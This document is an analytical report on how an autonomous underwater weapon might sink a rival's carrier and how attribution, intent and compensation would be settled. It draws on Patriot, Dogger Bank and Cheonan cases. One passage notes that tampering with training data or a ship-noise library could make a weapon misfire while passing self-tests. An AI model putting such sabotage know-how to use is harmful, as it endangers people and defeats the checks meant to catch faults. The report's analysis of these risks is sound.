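# When an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target: liability and compensation between rival states

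## The scenario and the terms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades and are now buying more capable ones in quantity. Like any weapon, they can hit the wrong target. If one mistakenly hits a rival state's ship or aircraft in peacetime, the state that has lost people and property has to find out what happened, choose a response and work out what the other state owes. The international law of state responsibility governs that last step. It determines when a state is responsible for a breach and what it then owes.

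The scenario is invented. State A and State B are rivals with large navies. They are at peace, but relations are bad and both patrol the same disputed strait. A keeps an armed uncrewed underwater vehicle there, in effect a small submarine, which its navy has set to patrol a fixed area and torpedo any vessel that attacks A's forces. When B's aircraft carrier makes an ordinary passage through the strait, the vehicle's software classes it as an attacker, and the vehicle fires a salvo that sinks it. This is a misidentification, which means that the weapon has classed an object as a valid target when it is not one. Nobody in A's government wanted the attack, but B's government cannot be sure of that.

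The scenario assumes that the carrier sinks because the answers matter most when the losses are largest. Carriers are hard to sink, but a damaged one would raise the same questions. According to the US Navy, USS Gerald R. Ford, the largest carrier in service, cost about $13 billion to build, excluding its aircraft, and carries roughly 4,500 people when its air wing is aboard. If most of them died, B would have lost more people than the United States lost at Pearl Harbor in 1941, an attack that brought the country into a world war within a day. Pearl Harbor was deliberate, but on the first night B may have no way to tell whether the sinking was too.

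Suppose that years earlier the two governments had signed a compensation contract, an agreement that fixes in advance what one state pays the other if its weapon attacks by mistake. Its clauses could take many forms. Under such a contract, B would receive the price of the carrier without having to prove that anyone in A was careless, and A could admit responsibility and pay for the ship instead of facing a war. The two states might not keep to the contract, however, once a carrier had been sunk.

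The proposal is hypothetical, since no pair of rival states has announced a contract of this kind. The closest published work is *War Torts* (2016), an article by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. She opens with a torpedo-armed autonomous weapon that patrols a preset region and attacks whatever it identifies as an enemy warship, and asks whether anyone is liable if it sinks a cruise ship. Crootof argues for strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not anyone was at fault. Lawyers who write on the use of force have since analysed similar cases. A compensation contract is more modest than a general rule because it binds only the two states that sign it, but it is also more demanding because it has to cover the loss of a carrier. Money is a familiar remedy for civilian losses such as a cruise ship. A carrier is a large part of B's fighting force, so B has to work out how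 the loss affects its defence before it can put a value on it.

Officials already rehearse crises in this setting. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account by the funder Founders Pledge, describes a workshop at a Washington think tank where current and former policymakers, officers and AI experts played through a crisis set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the air and at sea. The players considered how the crisis would unfold depending on what the two powers had agreed beforehand. They discussed measures such as hotlines, recognisable signals and areas closed to autonomous systems, but not payment for accidents.

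### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely used definition comes from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without waiting for approval.

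The definition depends on who picks the target, so a weapon with no one on board is not necessarily autonomous. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) recounts a clash in March 2023 in which a Russian fighter struck a US Air Force drone over the Black Sea and the Americans lost the aircraft. Pilots on the ground were flying the drone, and a person at a console decides when a remotely piloted drone fires. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. It sifts sensor data and suggests candidates to an officer, who decides on each attack. Even an officer who approves every candidate in a few seconds has made a choice, and investigators can ask the officer why, though the distinction looks slight in that case.

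Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, classifies machines by what the operator can do once they are running. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless the operator intervenes, which takes time because the operator must first notice that something is wrong. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can watch the machine and correct it before the damage is done. Scharre's example is a household thermostat, whose owner learns on coming home whether it worked. A's vehicle is in this last category because radio hardly penetrates seawater, and its controllers ashore may learn of the sinking from the news.

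Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would stop describing human control in terms of loops. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he objects that the phrase suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided missiles lack. The directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and a commander can exercise that before launch. This correction is useful in a dispute between states because, although nobody in A's navy chose the carrier, somebody did choose the strait, the patrol area and the rule for what to attack, and it is hard to see how A could disown those choices.

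A group of government experts has arrived at similar wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its chair told a later UN meeting that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the group's text largely follows the American definition but covers only systems capable of attacks that kill people. In an automatic UN transcript, the chair explains that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, and that the group considered and rejected wording about what it was designed to do. So A could not exclude its vehicle by explaining that it had built the torpedoes to stop ships and not to kill sailors.

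The chair drew a further distinction that bears directly on the strait. A particular formation of ships that officers have picked out themselves is a "specific group of targets", and a weapon they send against it may fall outside the text. A weapon falls inside the text if officers name only a category, such as "any vessel that attacks our forces", and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. The group's draft from the previous winter, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components. That description fits A's vehicle fairly well, as the fault could lie in the sonar, the software, the torpedo or the way they fit together.

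None of this is legally binding. The chair spoke of a "working characterization", and Turkey put on record that the experts' text creates no new legal obligations. In November 2026 the convention's 128 member states failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia among the opponents. The experts will continue drafting through 2027 and 2028, and the states have put off deciding whether the result should be binding. Because there is no treaty on autonomous weapons yet, B would have to base its case against A on general rules that long predate the vehicle.

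Autonomous weapons were in use before diplomats began discussing them. The US Navy has deployed Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships at close range, since 1980. Horowitz explains that a sailor normally controls the gun, but can switch it to an automatic mode to engage targets by itself when more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track. Phalanx has recently protected ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive into, are a newer type. Dawes (2021), in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban*, describes the Turkish Kargu-2 as a cross between a quadcopter and a bomb, with artificial intelligence for finding and tracking targets. It may have attacked people autonomously in Libya's civil war, though that remains uncertain.

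A homing missile is only semi-autonomous when a pilot fires it at a particular aircraft, because the pilot has chosen the target. One that flies off, turns on its seeker and finds a target for itself is autonomous, although the two kinds may look the same from outside. Lundgren and Wood say that anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar transmitters, have met the standard definition of an autonomous weapon for decades, as have missile interceptors and even landmines.

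Lundgren and Wood consider the definition too broad because it could cover a chatbot that picks out foreigners online and sends them propaganda. This breadth matters little when deciding who pays for a carrier, since B's loss is the same whether a simple fuse or a neural network set off the charge. Their objection to the word "can" matters more. Read strictly, a weapon that "can" select targets is one in working order, so a rule for such weapons might stop applying when one breaks down, which is exactly when B would need it. Lundgren and Wood therefore add "if properly functioning" to the definition.

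Governments also have reasons to define the term narrowly. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A state that signed a compensation contract using that definition might never have to pay. The term is still disputed in Washington. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that no one can agree on what it means, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions without starting again.

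Even a weapon that recognises ships well could make A's mistake, because A's vehicle may have correctly classed the ship as a carrier but wrongly classed its behaviour as an attack. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine autonomous weapons proving effective against ships and planes than against individual people, and a carrier is about as distinctive as a ship can be. These may be reasons to doubt that a modern weapon would mistake a carrier for something else, but they don't rule out an error about its behaviour.

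### What officials have to settle

B's government needs to know whose weapon it was. A torpedo has no flag to identify it, more than one navy uses the strait, and much of the evidence is on the seabed. The government also needs to know why the weapon fired. A may have ordered the attack, the software may have failed, a third state may have tampered with it, or the carrier may have done something that met the vehicle's rule for identifying an attacker. B must also decide whether to retaliate, and it will be under pressure to decide well before it knows these things. If B hits back at what it believes was an assault, and A responds to what it sees as an unprovoked strike, the result is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through steps that neither side meant to have that effect. The legal questions tend to come last: whether A broke international law, what it owes, and how B could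 collect.

"Attribution" has a factual and a legal meaning. In factual attribution, divers, engineers and intelligence officers establish whose weapon it was, what made it fire, and whether anyone intended the attack. Legal attribution is the rule by which an act counts as the act of a state, and lawyers apply it to the facts that others have found. In the strait, legal attribution is fairly easy, because a navy's acts count as its state's acts even when no sailor is at the trigger. Factual attribution could take months. The difficulty could be reversed if a militia had stolen the vehicle and released it in the strait. Investigators might trace every component to A's shipyards, but lawyers would still have to argue over whether A was responsible for the attack.

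Intent is probably the hardest fact to establish. An autonomous craft and a remotely piloted one may differ only in software, and Founders Pledge points out that a rival cannot verify software from a distance. Many piloted craft may also carry an autonomous mode for use when communications fail. So when A blames the machine, B at first has only A's word, and a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. This is a problem for a contract that pays for mistakes, because someone must first show that the attack was a mistake.

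No court can force a great power to pay. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, hears a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, by treaty, by standing declaration or for that dispute alone. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a standing declaration in force, with exceptions. If B won a judgment and A ignored it, B could ask the Security Council to act, but a permanent member can veto measures against itself. National courts offer little more help, because state immunity generally bars claims over what a foreign navy does at sea. B will therefore be compensated only if A chooses to pay or B can make refusing worse for A than paying.

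## How an autonomous weapon comes to attack the wrong target

A weapon can hit the wrong ship because a part has broken, or even when every part works as its designers intended. State A's vehicle may have picked up sound from a real carrier, run software its navy had approved, and fired torpedoes that worked. To explain such an attack, engineers examine in order how the weapon detected an object, classified it, compared it with a target profile (the description of what it may attack), and attacked. An error at any step carries over into the later ones.

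### From detection to attack

The vehicle detects ships by picking up engine and propeller noise through underwater microphones. In a busy strait, the noise of several ships overlaps, and layers of warmer and colder water bend the sound. The software may merge two ships into one, put a ship in the wrong place, or lose track of a ship and register it as a new one when it is detected again. A carrier that seems to appear suddenly beside one of A's frigates is more likely to be mistaken for an attacker.

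Classification means deciding what the object is. Kramer (2026) explains in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that developers train modern software on thousands of images until it has derived its own rules for a category such as "military truck", and that no one can then fully predict what it will do. The software is least reliable in surroundings that its training examples did not cover. An opponent can also fool it with camouflage or with a decoy that imitates a warship's noise. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted in Air Force Times, considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

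Allied forces guard against mistakes with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radio signal queries an aircraft and its transponder replies with a code. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the aircraft may be civilian. The system does not help between rivals, because A and B do not share codes and B's carrier could never send A's vehicle a correct reply.

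At the matching step, the vehicle may recognise the carrier but mistake its behaviour for an attack. Carriers turn into the wind and speed up to launch aircraft. If one of A's frigates lay upwind, a routine launch could look like a charge at the frigate.

Even an accurate weapon can also hit the wrong target if its target profile or target list is out of date. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them pupils. According to the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, reported by the New York Times (2026), officers had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, and the building had once been part of the military base next door. The Decoder reported that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.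 The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources, who said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting software displayed alerts. These accounts rest largely on leaks. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its own report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

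Officers had set the Minab missile's coordinates, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Commanders had used AI earlier, when choosing what to strike. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Critics blamed Claude for the strike on the school, but former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who had compiled the target lists before the war. They seem right about where the error began, but the software may still have contributed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. At that pace, officers have little time to check old entries in a target database, and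 a system that draws on the same database will repeat its errors.

In the last step, the attack itself, the munition's own seeker may take over. On 1 July 2016 a Taiwanese corvette was in port at Kaohsiung, a few hours before an exercise. According to the defence ministry's findings, reported in the Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016), a petty officer set two Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missiles to combat mode and left a subordinate alone to enter target coordinates. The subordinate continued through the launch procedure and gave the command to fire both. A simulation device stopped one, but the other hit a Taiwanese fishing boat 40 nautical miles away, killing the captain and injuring three crew members. Chen, in *MND explains cause of missile incident*, adds that the sailors had connected four missiles when only two had safety devices, and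 that a navy spokesman admitted the drill orders had been ambiguous.

People caused the launch, but nobody chose the fishing boat as the missile's target. A ministry source told Defense News (2016) that the sailor had entered a simulated target at sea, and sounded almost proud that the missile had found a small carbon-fibre boat with a faint radar signature. Baird Maritime's *Rogue Taiwanese missile sparks speculation* describes the weapon as "active-homing", meaning it sends out a signal and steers towards the echo. It probably flew to where a warship was supposed to be and homed on the nearest thing that returned an echo. This is an inference, because the ministry's published explanation covers the launch but not the seeker. The missile stayed on Taiwan's side of the median line in the strait. If it had hit a Chinese vessel there, Taiwan would have had to persuade Beijing that a junior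 sailor had pressed the wrong button during a rehearsal.

In a more recent case, a weapon selected its own target when no operator could have stopped it. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer reported in The New York Times in August that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that close to it the drone picked its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. The drone never reached its target because, The Insider reports, it failed to steer around a building and exploded nearby.

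The evidence for autonomy comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who are not neutral, but much of it is physical. Meduza (2026) notes that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried small, unencrypted Nvidia computers, and Ukrainian officials say the code on them showed which objects the drones had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the computer model from photographs. None of this shows that a drone misidentified its target. Local air defence officials believe that Russia was deliberately aiming at pumps and propane tanks, so the drone may have selected an intended target and then flown into a wall.

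An intruder could tamper with any of these steps by feeding the sensors a false signal, corrupting the examples from which the software learns, or altering the profile. Changing one entry in the vehicle's library of ship noises might make the vehicle treat carriers as attackers while it still passed every self-test.

### False alarms when real targets are rare

Even a weapon with none of these faults will make some mistakes, and they matter more when valid targets are rare. Suppose that 500 ships pass A's vehicle and one of them is a valid target. The software flags a valid target 95% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the other ships. On average, it will wrongly flag about five ships and correctly flag about one, so a flagged ship has only about a 16% chance of being a valid target.

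The conclusion is wrong because there are so many other ships. One per cent of 499 is 4.99, so on average the software flags about five wrong ships. It flags the right one 0.95 times on average. The chance that a flagged ship is the valid target is therefore

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 4.99) ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. A vehicle that fired at every flagged ship would attack about five wrong ships for each right one.

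Better recognition of real targets hardly helps. Even if the software never missed one, the chance that a flagged ship is the right one would rise only to 17%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a lower false-alarm rate. The average number of wrong flags has to drop from 4.99 to 0.05. Across the 499 ships that aren't the target, that is a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of the starting rate.

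| Share of other ships wrongly flagged | Average number of wrong flags | Chance that a flagged ship is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.99 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% |

Checking a ship again with a different kind of sensor is much more useful than having the same software examine it twice through the same microphones, because the software's errors on the two occasions are usually related. If the carrier's engine noise misled the software at noon, it will probably do so again at 12:05. If the errors were unrelated, the software would wrongly flag the same ship both times in only 1% of 1% of cases, which is 0.01%.

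In peacetime, a larger share of flags are false alarms, because there may be no valid target. If there is none, every flag is a false alarm, however good the software. With 500 ships passing each week and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the vehicle would still flag two or three innocent ships a year. A's navy could demand stronger evidence before the vehicle fires, but the vehicle would then miss more of the real attackers that the navy put it in the strait to stop.

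### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, faced similar odds during the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine hostile ballistic missiles in thirty days, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The two aircraft made up 18% of the eleven engagements by American units, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army's research laboratory. Two errors in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%, half the rate that would have been good enough for the 500 ships. Errors were still a large share of engagements because enemy missiles were so much rarer than friendly aircraft.

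The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March when a Patriot battery's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system queried the jet's IFF transponder and got no reply, and the crew fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land met them. The board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen had no reason to use the procedure for returning without a working transponder.

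The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. According to the ministry's summary, the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The two sources may be counting from different moments, but either way the crew had little time to question the classification.

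Because a crew fired the missile, the battery was not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But those procedures left little room for human judgement. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations, and traces it to choices that designers, programmers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

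### Why errors repeat and tests miss them

Two vehicles with identical software are much more likely to make the same mistake than two human lookouts are. Suppose A has ten of these vehicles in the strait, all within range of the carrier, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for an attacker. If their errors were independent, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one fired and almost no chance that all ten did. If they shared every error, there would be only a 1% chance of an attack, but all ten would fire at once if it happened.

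Real fleets lie somewhere between these two cases, since each vehicle picks up the carrier's sound from a different place. The average number of mistaken attacks is the same in both cases, but shared software concentrates them on a single day. B would also find it hard to believe that a salvo from ten directions was an accident. An advantage of identical software is that engineers who find the fault can correct it across the fleet, provided they can reach vehicles that spend weeks under water.

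Tests before deployment may miss such faults, because demonstrating a low error rate takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, A's navy would need about 30,000 independent encounters with innocent ships without a false alarm. It could run that many in simulation, but a simulation contains only the conditions its designers thought to include. A also cannot use B's carrier in the trials, so it has to rely on recordings and guesses about how the ship sounds and manoeuvres. These are least reliable for the rare situations that matter most.

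On the Tornado's last flight, its transponder was not working, the battery lacked codes and communications equipment, and the aircraft's descent resembled a missile's. A tester who multiplied the probabilities of these four conditions would have dismissed the combination as very unlikely. The result would have been an underestimate, because the faults were connected. The board suspected that the battery's poor communications were part of the reason it lacked the codes.

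Testers sometimes find a fault in time, but this protects nobody unless someone acts on the results. Hawley reviewed about twenty years of Patriot assessments and found that operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and training did not warn crews about it. The army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board likewise could not understand why nobody had fixed the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war. When the army tested new Patriot software after the war, Hawley reports, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too common.

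### Whether people make fewer mistakes

People misidentify targets too. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, after mistaking it for a fighter. The Defense Science Board lists a third friendly-fire incident from 2003, in which the pilot of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. The error at Minab began with records that people had failed to update, and a sailor launched the Taiwanese missile by mistake.

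Some experts go further and argue that weapons should have to carry AI. According to Kramer, they reason that a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit, while a weapon with AI can at least make a decision before it strikes. Minab is a fair example for them, because a missile trained to recognise and avoid schools might have turned away. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit organisation, suggests in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that software advising human targeting officers could also improve armed forces' record on civilian casualties. She still wants people to remain accountable.

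Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, expects the opposite. She says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that targeting systems chain several algorithms, and the flaws of one feed into the next. People then tend to accept the recommendation without looking for other evidence. The Patriot crews did much the same with far older software.

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has tried to measure the effect of Project Maven's image-recognition software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after the software arrived there in December 2017. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures. In the two years before, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it recorded 153 alleged strikes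 and at least 79 deaths. Most of the rise in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

These figures count against the claim that AI had made the strikes more precise, but they don't show that AI caused the extra deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which attacks used the software. Shabibi describes one attack that did. During a raid in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. Two men died. The survivor said they had been driving home from work at an olive press,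 but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but if the survivor's account is true, the commander misjudged what it was.

This evidence does not establish whether people or machines make more mistakes. A fair comparison would give both the same ships, the same sensor data and the same proportion of real targets, and count the mistakes of each. Neither the Patriot record nor the Somali one allows that comparison, because people and software worked together in both. Software may well make fewer mistakes than people on clear images of distinctive targets.

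A sailor in the strait who sees B's carrier approach knows that the two countries are at peace and that a surprise attack would be extraordinary. This low base rate of attack is a reason to wait or to radio the carrier. A's vehicle takes the base rate into account only if someone has programmed it to, and it has no radio link to the carrier under water. These limitations have little to do with how well it recognizes targets.

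## Finding out whose weapon it was and why it fired

B's investigators have to establish whose weapon sank the carrier before they can find out why it fired or whether anyone meant it to, because they cannot request the weapon's software without knowing who owns it.

B's leaders will have to decide how to respond long before the investigators finish. In a war between missile-armed fleets, the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. A surprise salvo could turn the smaller navy into the larger one within minutes, so if B suspects that the sinking was the start of a war, it has a reason to act that night.

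The loss of the South Korean corvette Cheonan illustrates the gap between the two timescales. On the evening of 26 March 2010, an explosion broke the ship apart near the sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. A second South Korean warship hurried to the scene and, 99 minutes after the explosion, began firing 133 rounds at a radar contact moving at more than 40 knots, according to United Nations Command's *Special investigation of the sinking of the Republic of Korea ship Cheonan* (2010). The contact turned out to be birds. Investigators announced the cause of the sinking 55 days after it happened.

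### Whose weapon it was

The earliest evidence is the noise of the torpedoes' motors, which the sonar on B's escorts will probably have recorded. Analysts can compare it within hours with any older recordings of A's torpedoes, though B may have none of a new model. Seismic stations register the explosion within minutes, and their records help to establish where it happened and how large it was, but not who caused it. Radar cannot detect a submerged vehicle, though it may show which ships passed earlier and could have released one. A holds the best evidence, which is its record of its own vehicles and where it sent them. It could quickly settle the question by admitting that one of them had been in the strait.

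Without that admission, B needs wreckage. South Korea set up a Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group within a week of the Cheonan's loss. The group's report, *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* (2010), lists its members as 25 experts from Korean agencies, 22 military experts, three people the National Assembly had recommended, and 24 foreigners from the United States, Australia, Britain and Sweden. Salvage crews raised the stern on 15 April and the bow on 24 April.

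The group began with 15 possible causes, among them an exploding magazine, metal fatigue and running aground, and soon ruled out all but a moored mine and a torpedo exploding under the keel. The blast bent the keel upwards and cut wires without leaving any trace of heat. Eleven stations recorded two infrasound waves 1.1 seconds apart, which fits an underwater explosion, where a pulsing gas bubble follows the shock wave. This was good evidence of how the ship sank, but it did not identify the attacker.

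On 15 May, the fiftieth day, a trawler with a special net brought up a set of propellers, a motor and a steering section from near the site of the explosion. The parts matched drawings of the CHT-02D torpedo in a brochure that North Korea gave to foreign buyers. One part had a handwritten-style label in Korean meaning "No. 1", like the label on a North Korean torpedo that the South already had. Five days later the group announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship.

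North Korea offered that model for export, so the parts alone could not show who had fired the torpedo. The group relied on intelligence to connect it with a North Korean submarine. A few small submarines and their mother ship had left a North Korean base two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it, while the submarines of neighbouring countries were in or near their home ports. B would find it harder to make this connection from port movements, because A's vehicle can wait in the strait for weeks and has no crew to bring home.

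Investigators can work much faster on land. A mine exploded on the southern side of Korea's Demilitarized Zone on 21 September 2026, and nine days later UN Command, the American-led force that oversees the armistice, announced that the mine was North Korean. UN Command staff had inspected the site with the South Korean military (Park, 2026, *UN Command says DMZ blast involving North Korean mine violated armistice*). B's salvage ships, by contrast, would have to work in a strait that A's navy also patrols.

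Investigators can also trace the owner through the supply chain, by reading serial numbers off the recovered parts and asking the manufacturers who bought them. This can take weeks or months and depends on the cooperation of companies and foreign governments. It works best for parts that only one navy uses. Commercial parts are much weaker evidence because anyone can buy them. For example, the drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia were Russian but carried computers from Nvidia, an American company. A third state that wanted A and B to fight could frame A by building a vehicle from commercial motors, batteries and computers and adding a few parts that A's navy is known to buy.

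### Why it fired

Once B knows that the vehicle was A's, it needs to find out what caused the attack. According to Abou-Elias and Mauldin's *(AI)mageddon*, the error could lie in the sensor, the code, the algorithm, human orders, or "emergent behavior", which is unprogrammed behavior that arises from the way the parts interact. Investigators need different records for each possibility.

To check for a software fault, investigators need the exact software version the vehicle ran and its sonar recordings. They can then replay the encounter on a copy of the software. If the copy also fires, they can change one thing at a time, such as slowing the carrier or removing A's frigate from the recording, until it stops firing. To check for bad data, they need the training examples and the library of ship noises, with a record of who changed them and when. Faulty orders should show up in the mission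 file, which contains the patrol area and the rule for what to attack.

Tampering is easiest to detect when an intruder has altered the vehicle's software after A approved it, because the software then differs from the approved copy. If the intruder corrupted the training examples before approval, the two copies match and comparing them won't expose the tampering, so engineers would have to search the training data. They would also have to consider that B might have done it, which would affect A's legal responsibility as well as B's.

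A holds almost all of these records. B may recover the vehicle and its memory, but a vehicle can sink in deep water or erase its data, and A will be looking for it too. If the records are complete and the owner cooperates, engineers might find the cause in weeks. It can take much longer, even between allies; the British summary of the Tornado inquiry dates from the year after the loss.

The cause of an attack can stay unclear even when investigators hear witnesses, as they did after the Dogger Bank incident. On the night of 21–22 October 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, a Russian fleet on its way to the Far East fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea for ten to twelve minutes. Two fishermen died and one boat sank. The Royal Navy prepared for war. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, France proposed an international inquiry, and Britain and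 Russia agreed on a commission of five admirals, one each from the British, Russian, American, French and Austrian navies. The commission reported on 26 February 1905, about four months after the shooting.

The American ambassador in London sent the full report home in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905). The admirals traced the error to events well before the first shot. Russian agents had passed on rumours of Japanese torpedo boats in European waters. A supply ship that had fallen behind with engine trouble then fired on a Swedish steamer and other vessels, and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". The fleet's commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, calculated that these attackers could reach him at about one in the morning. At about that time his lookouts saw a green rocket, which was a fishing signal, and then what seemed to be an unlit ship coming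 towards them.

Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers a little earlier, turned a searchlight on them, seen that they were harmless and sailed on. Most of the commissioners concluded that there had been no torpedo boats and that Rozhestvensky was not justified in opening fire. But they could not determine what his ships had been shooting at, or why those firing to port had kept firing. They suspected that the first target had been the Russian cruiser Aurora, which several Russian shells had hit. No officer from the Aurora appeared before them, and Russia did not produce the cruiser's logs.

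### Whether anyone meant it

Evidence of intent lies in the orders, messages and testimony that show what people decided. The Dogger Bank commissioners had Russian evidence of what the men on the flagship's bridge had seen and feared. The Cheonan investigators had no such witnesses. UN Command, which reviewed their work, still called the attack "deliberate and premeditated", although its published findings include no intercepted order or confession. It inferred intent from the evidence that a submarine had gone to the area and fired. That is reasonable when a crew has to find the target, aim and launch the torpedo. If A's autonomous vehicle fires, B can infer that A put it in the strait and armed it, but not that A wanted to sink the carrier.

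The same difficulty could soon arise in Korean waters. North Korea announced in October 2026 that it had tested Zam-2.0, a high-speed torpedo equipped with AI. Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*, notes that state media published no pictures, so the weapon may do less than state media claim. If it does choose its own targets, Pyongyang would have a second excuse after an attack, because it could admit that the torpedo was its own and blame the software.

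B has nobody to question about the moment of firing, since the people closest to it are the programmers and the officers who wrote the mission file. B also has no radio link to intercept. When an operator flies a drone, a rival may be able to pick up signals between operator and drone just before an attack. A's vehicle sends no such signals whether it has made a mistake or is carrying out a plan that someone loaded before it left port, so B can't use their absence to tell which happened.

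A's engineers may honestly not know why the software classified an aircraft launch as a charge at the frigate. A government that had ordered the attack would want them to give the same answer. It could also have disguised its order as poor engineering, for example by lowering the score at which the vehicle treats a large ship as an attacker, a change that a careless programmer might also have made.

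The better evidence of intent comes from before the launch and from elsewhere in A's forces. Investigators would ask who last changed the target profile and whether that person gave a reason. Within hours, and without A's help, B can check some of what A's other forces were doing. An accident is less likely if A dispersed its bombers and sent its submarines to sea the day before. Finding one of A's frigates sailing unprepared within range of the carrier's aircraft would be evidence against a plan, though a government that wanted to look innocent might arrange that.

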